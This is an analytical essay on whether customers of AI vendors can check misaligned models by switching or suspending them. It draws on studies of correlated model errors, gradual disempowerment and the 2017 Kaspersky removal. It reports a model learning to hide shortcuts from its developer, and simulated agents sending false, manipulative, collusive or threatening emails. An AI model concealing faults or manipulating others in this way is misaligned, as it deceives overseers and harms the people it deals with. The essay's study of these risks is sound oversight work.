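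Finally, the developer loses revenue when customers leave, which gives it a reason to fix the fault, but also to stop the complaints without fixing it, which can be easier. When Google accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts, the model mainly learned not to mention them. A developer in a hurry to win back customers might similarly teach its model to hide the fault without realising it, so buyers would want an outside evaluator to check the repair.

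### Harm that falls on other people

In the earlier example, a buyer with no arrangements for leaving would lose $12 million by stopping, so it stopped once the chance of $100 million of harm reached 12 percent. That assumed it counted all of the harm. If it bears only a quarter of the harm and ignores the rest, it weighs $12 million against $25 million and keeps using the system until the probability reaches 48 percent. Early evidence of misalignment will rarely persuade anyone that the probability is that high.

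Courts or lawmakers could make buyers pay for more of the harm. A buyer that paid for half of it would stop using the system at 24 percent. But a company worth $50 million can't pay for a $1 billion disaster, and the worst outcomes of misalignment could be far larger than that.

The buyer's share of the harm matters less when leaving is cheap. If a replacement is ready and no payments are owed, stopping costs $2.5 million, so a buyer that bears a quarter of the harm stops when the chance of harm reaches 10 percent. An unprepared buyer stops later, even if it bears all the harm.

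The example assumes, however, that the buyer's own decision prevents the harm. When thousands of organisations run the same model, even a buyer that cared about everyone affected would have only a weak reason to be the first to stop using it.

### Competitors that keep using the system

A company that stops using an AI system while its rivals keep using theirs may also lose customers. Suppose the buyer in the example loses another $3 million a month to competitors while it has no system. Six months without a replacement now costs it $24 million instead of $6 million, and its threshold rises from 12 to 30 percent. If it also bears only a quarter of the harm, stopping costs $30 million and saves it at most $25 million, so it won't stop even if it is certain.

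Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this kind of pressure could eventually cause people to lose their influence over the economy, culture and government, without any AI system trying to seize power. They say these institutions serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI becomes better and cheaper than staff, companies that keep strict human oversight lose ground to those that don't. Companies and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes it easier to hand over more work. The companies that profit can then spend money to shape laws and public opinion, which makes the problem harder for governments to correct. They add that boycotts and consumer choice would become weaker controls, because people who earn less have less money to withhold.

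Buyers may be least able to stop using AI when it is most capable, which is also when a misaligned system could do the most damage. A benefits office that has moved its clerks to other jobs already faces a small version of this problem.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper, disputes how strong the pressure would be. It points out that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. Only a few countries and AI companies lead the field, and they deal with each other repeatedly, so each has a reason to keep an agreement because the others could abandon it later. Governments can also regulate companies.

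These replies are reasonable, but they help less with the question of whether buyers can be a safeguard. The notes mostly assume that developers have solved alignment and that people can therefore get truthful advice from AI about where they are heading. They concede that if alignment isn't solved, competition would push people towards relying on misaligned systems, which is when buyers would need to stop using them. The point about small numbers also applies more to developers and governments than to buyers, who number in the thousands.

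Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that slows it down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, so a society is unlikely to slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. The cities that dropped Flock's cameras fit this view, but they are weak evidence about companies, because a city doesn't lose business to the next town when it covers a camera.

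The extra $3 million a month disappears if the buyer's competitors stop at the same time. Competition is therefore a strong objection to relying on buyers who act alone, but a much weaker one if a rule or agreement makes them stop together.

### A replacement with the same fault

Changing vendors achieves little if the new model has the same fault. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a question wrong give the same wrong answer. They used the published results of two large multiple-choice tests:

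| Models compared | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when different companies had built them. A buyer would naturally choose an accurate model as its replacement, so the new model may make the same mistakes as the old one.

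Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by up to 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms' rankings were unrelated, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. With the language models' rankings, about 20 percent got none. Some of these rejections are fair, because every firm was filling the same job and a poorly qualified applicant should rank low with all of them.

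Newer studies have found shared mistakes in programming too. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. When three programs voted on each answer, reliability improved only 43 percent as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus compared 48 programs that AI agents wrote to the same specification, and traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A well-known experiment with human programmers had found much the same, so these overlaps come partly from the task and not only from how developers train their models.

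Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The models' figure probably overstates how much they share a flaw. If three forecasters each give an event a 30 percent chance and it happens, all three miss by 70 percentage points, even if each reasoned well and independently.

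All of these studies measure mistakes, and a misaligned model might make very few. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question by studying simulations in which models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a year and emailed each other. Across 20 simulations with 13 models, it classed 12.6 percent of 2,583 emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. Every simulation produced misaligned emails, although the instructions didn't ask for them. False claims were the most common kind, and some of those may have been honest errors.

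The odds of such an email were 58 percent higher when the sender was low on stock, and 65 percent higher when it was answering a misaligned email. A replacement model under the same pressures might therefore behave similarly. But Li and colleagues also found that rates varied widely between models, so a buyer that tests several replacements could well find a better one.

A buyer can also look for a replacement that works differently from its current model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how much structure the answers of 38 models have in common by how well those answers compress together as computer files. Pairs of models with less in common were somewhat less likely to give the same wrong answer on ten other tests. When five models voted, groups chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer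 wrong answers than equally capable groups. The method needs only the models' answers, so a buyer could use it without a vendor's help. The gain is modest, and nobody yet knows whether the method also predicts shared misalignment.

If there is an even chance that the replacement has the same fault, switching prevents only half the harm on average, so every threshold doubles. The unprepared buyer that bears a quarter of the harm would then have to be 96 percent sure. Staff, or an older program that doesn't use a language model, would be slower but much less likely to have that particular fault.

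### Too many customers leaving at once

Suppose three vendors handle 40, 30 and 30 percent of the work that buyers send to AI models, and each could take on 10 percent more work than it does now. If every customer of the largest vendor leaves, the other two can take on only 15 percent of that vendor's work.

Computing power seems to be scarce. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the shortage had driven bitter rivals into alliances. *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* (The Information) reported that start-ups that lease capacity and resell it were also struggling to find enough for their customers. But brokers told The Information that some AI developers had rented more capacity than they needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*).

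Rivals may also depend on the same suppliers. The Business Index's *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* (2026) described a day when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed for the same reason. A buyer that keeps a second vendor in reserve should ask whose data centres that vendor uses.

The best reply is that when customers abandon a model, the computers that ran it can run other models. A cloud company that hosts several developers' models could switch the idle machines to the others, perhaps within days or weeks. A developer that owns its data centres might refuse to rent them to a rival, but it could return to one of its older models if that model doesn't have the fault. Much of the work can also wait. A hospital that uses AI to check prescriptions needs capacity more urgently than an office that uses it to draft newsletters, though nobody currently has the job of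 deciding who goes first.

When capacity is scarce, the first buyers to leave have an advantage, even though leaving early can hurt them competitively. This advantage might help to overcome their reluctance, but it could also cause a panic. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money. A false rumour about a harmless model could start a similar rush. Buyers that can do the work by hand for a few weeks could wait to find out whether the rumour is true.

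### Buyers who want fewer safeguards

In the best-known use of buyer power so far, the Pentagon dropped Claude because Anthropic wouldn't remove two restrictions. Ordinary customers also have reasons, though milder ones, to want models with fewer restrictions. They notice when a refusal interrupts their work, but a misaligned model may do that work very well. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a possible future in which people choose AI that flatters them and plays down risks, and sellers invest less in truthfulness because fewer customers ask for it.

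Still, a single buyer that leaves over a safeguard can't make the developer remove it. Anthropic kept both restrictions and most of its other customers. The risk of losing a safeguard grows when a buyer can also stop others from buying, as the Pentagon tried to do, or when many buyers negotiate as one. A group that accounted for half of a developer's income could probably get a safeguard removed. Buyers who negotiate together should publish what they ask developers to change, so that outsiders can object. A legal minimum that no customer can negotiate away would be stronger protection.

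### The Kaspersky removal

The 2017 order is useful evidence because it made about a hundred buyers stop using the same supplier together. DHS set three deadlines:

- Within 30 days, agencies had to search their systems for Kaspersky products and report what they found and how they had searched.
- Within 60 days, they had to submit a removal plan that covered replacements, costs and any security functions they would lose.
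- After 90 days, they had to start removing the products and report progress every 30 days until they finished.

By mid-November 2017, 96 of 102 agencies had reported, and 15 percent had found the software, according to Nextgov's *DHS finds Kaspersky software at 15 percent of agencies* (2017). The other six were very small and lacked the staff to search. Jeanette Manfra, a senior cybersecurity official at DHS, said the software often came with new computers, so agencies didn't necessarily know they had bought it. Forbes' *Kaspersky Software Lingers On Sensitive Government Systems 2 Years After U.S. Ban* reported that, according to a DHS spokesperson, every agency had confirmed its compliance by 9 April 2018. That was 208 days after the order, nearly as long as the Pentagon took to replace Claude.

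The agencies stopped using the software because of a suspicion. Manfra told Congress that DHS had no conclusive evidence that anyone had breached networks through it. But the agencies had to obey the order, they could buy similar products from other companies, and none of them lost business to another by complying. Most organisations would find it much harder to give up a language model that does part of their work.

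The order covered only products sold under Kaspersky's name, not its code inside other companies' products. In December 2017 Congress banned the software from all government networks, including military ones, and from contractors' networks, with a deadline of 1 October 2018 (Nextgov's *As Kaspersky Deadline Approaches, Fears Loom That Contractors Aren't Prepared* (2018)). In May 2018 contractors were still checking their systems, according to The Washington Times (2018). Agencies had found Kaspersky code in routers and firewalls and had no money to replace them. One official told The Daily Beast, in *US Government Can't Get Controversial Kaspersky Lab Software Off Its Networks*, that removal would take "way longer than a year". Two years after the ban, the security company Expanse still found Kaspersky software on government systems, and its staff believed most of it was inside other suppliers'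 products.

An order to stop using a particular AI model would run into the same difficulty, because integrators build models into products with other names. Agencies could prepare by requiring each supplier to list the AI models its product uses.

DHS and the Defense Department had removed Kaspersky from their own networks years earlier, and lawmakers criticised the delay in warning the rest of the government (Nextgov's *Government Has Completed Phase Two of Kaspersky Ban* (2017)). Intelligence agencies may have had good reasons for secrecy, but the delay shows that one well-informed buyer doesn't automatically protect the others.

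### How buyers could act together

Buyers can start by asking for the same contract terms. GSA's AI clause sets common terms for agencies that order through its contracts, and the European model clauses do the same for public bodies that choose to adopt them. A small agency negotiating alone would have struggled to get the right to suspend a model at any time. But common terms mostly affect new purchases. GSA took Kaspersky off its government-wide contracts in July 2017, two months before the DHS order. In the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *A Survey of Compliance with the DHS Directive* (2018), the chairman of an oversight panel said that this "did not completely eliminate the threat".

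Sharing incident reports would probably help most with rare faults. Suppose a model does something alarming once in 100,000 requests, and 50 agencies each send it 20,000 requests a month. Each agency would see one such incident every five months and might dismiss it as a fluke. Together they would see ten a month. GSA's clause requires contractors to report some problems to the government, but it doesn't require agencies to tell each other what they have seen. Private companies may fear embarrassment or lawsuits if they share reports, so someone would have to collect the reports and remove the names.

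DORA already makes EU financial firms test their exit plans for critical functions, but there is little public evidence on whether the tests make leaving a supplier easier. Other organisations could run a simple drill based on the first step of the Kaspersky order, by picking a model and giving every department 30 days to list where it runs. An organisation that can't finish the list in that time isn't ready to stop using the model.

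Manual fallbacks are harder to keep because they cost money every week. Kulveit and colleagues call for stronger human control over important institutions, and for measures of how much companies leave to AI, such as the amount of money AI systems spend unsupervised. They don't propose a rule on fallbacks, but their argument about competition suggests that companies won't keep spare staff unless their rivals must as well. The cost can be modest. If staff at the pensions office in the earlier example sorted a tenth of its 10,000 weekly letters by hand, it would take them about 33 hours a week, roughly one person's job. One person couldn't take over all the sorting, but could train the people who would, and the office could use the hand-sorted letters to check the model's work.

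Most ambitiously, buyers could agree in advance on when they will all suspend a model. Twenty banks could agree, for example, that if two independent evaluators report the same serious fault, then within a day they will all stop letting the model move money on its own. They would stop less risky uses over the following weeks, which would give other vendors time to find capacity. Because the banks would all stop together, none would lose customers to the other nineteen. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals about whom they buy from, so the banks would probably need a regulator's approval. DORA already lets supervisors order many firms to suspend a critical supplier, but only as a last resort.

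A joint trigger also makes a mistake more expensive. If a half-month pause costs each bank $750,000, as in the earlier example, a false alarm costs the group $15 million. That is less than 1 percent of the $2 billion at stake if each bank's system could do $100 million of damage, so the group could tolerate quite a few false alarms. It would still need people to judge whether the evaluators' reports meet the agreed standard. Kulveit and colleagues warn that human review of AI decisions may come to depend on more AI. The banks should make sure their reviewers can read the evidence and decide without help from the model they may have to suspend.
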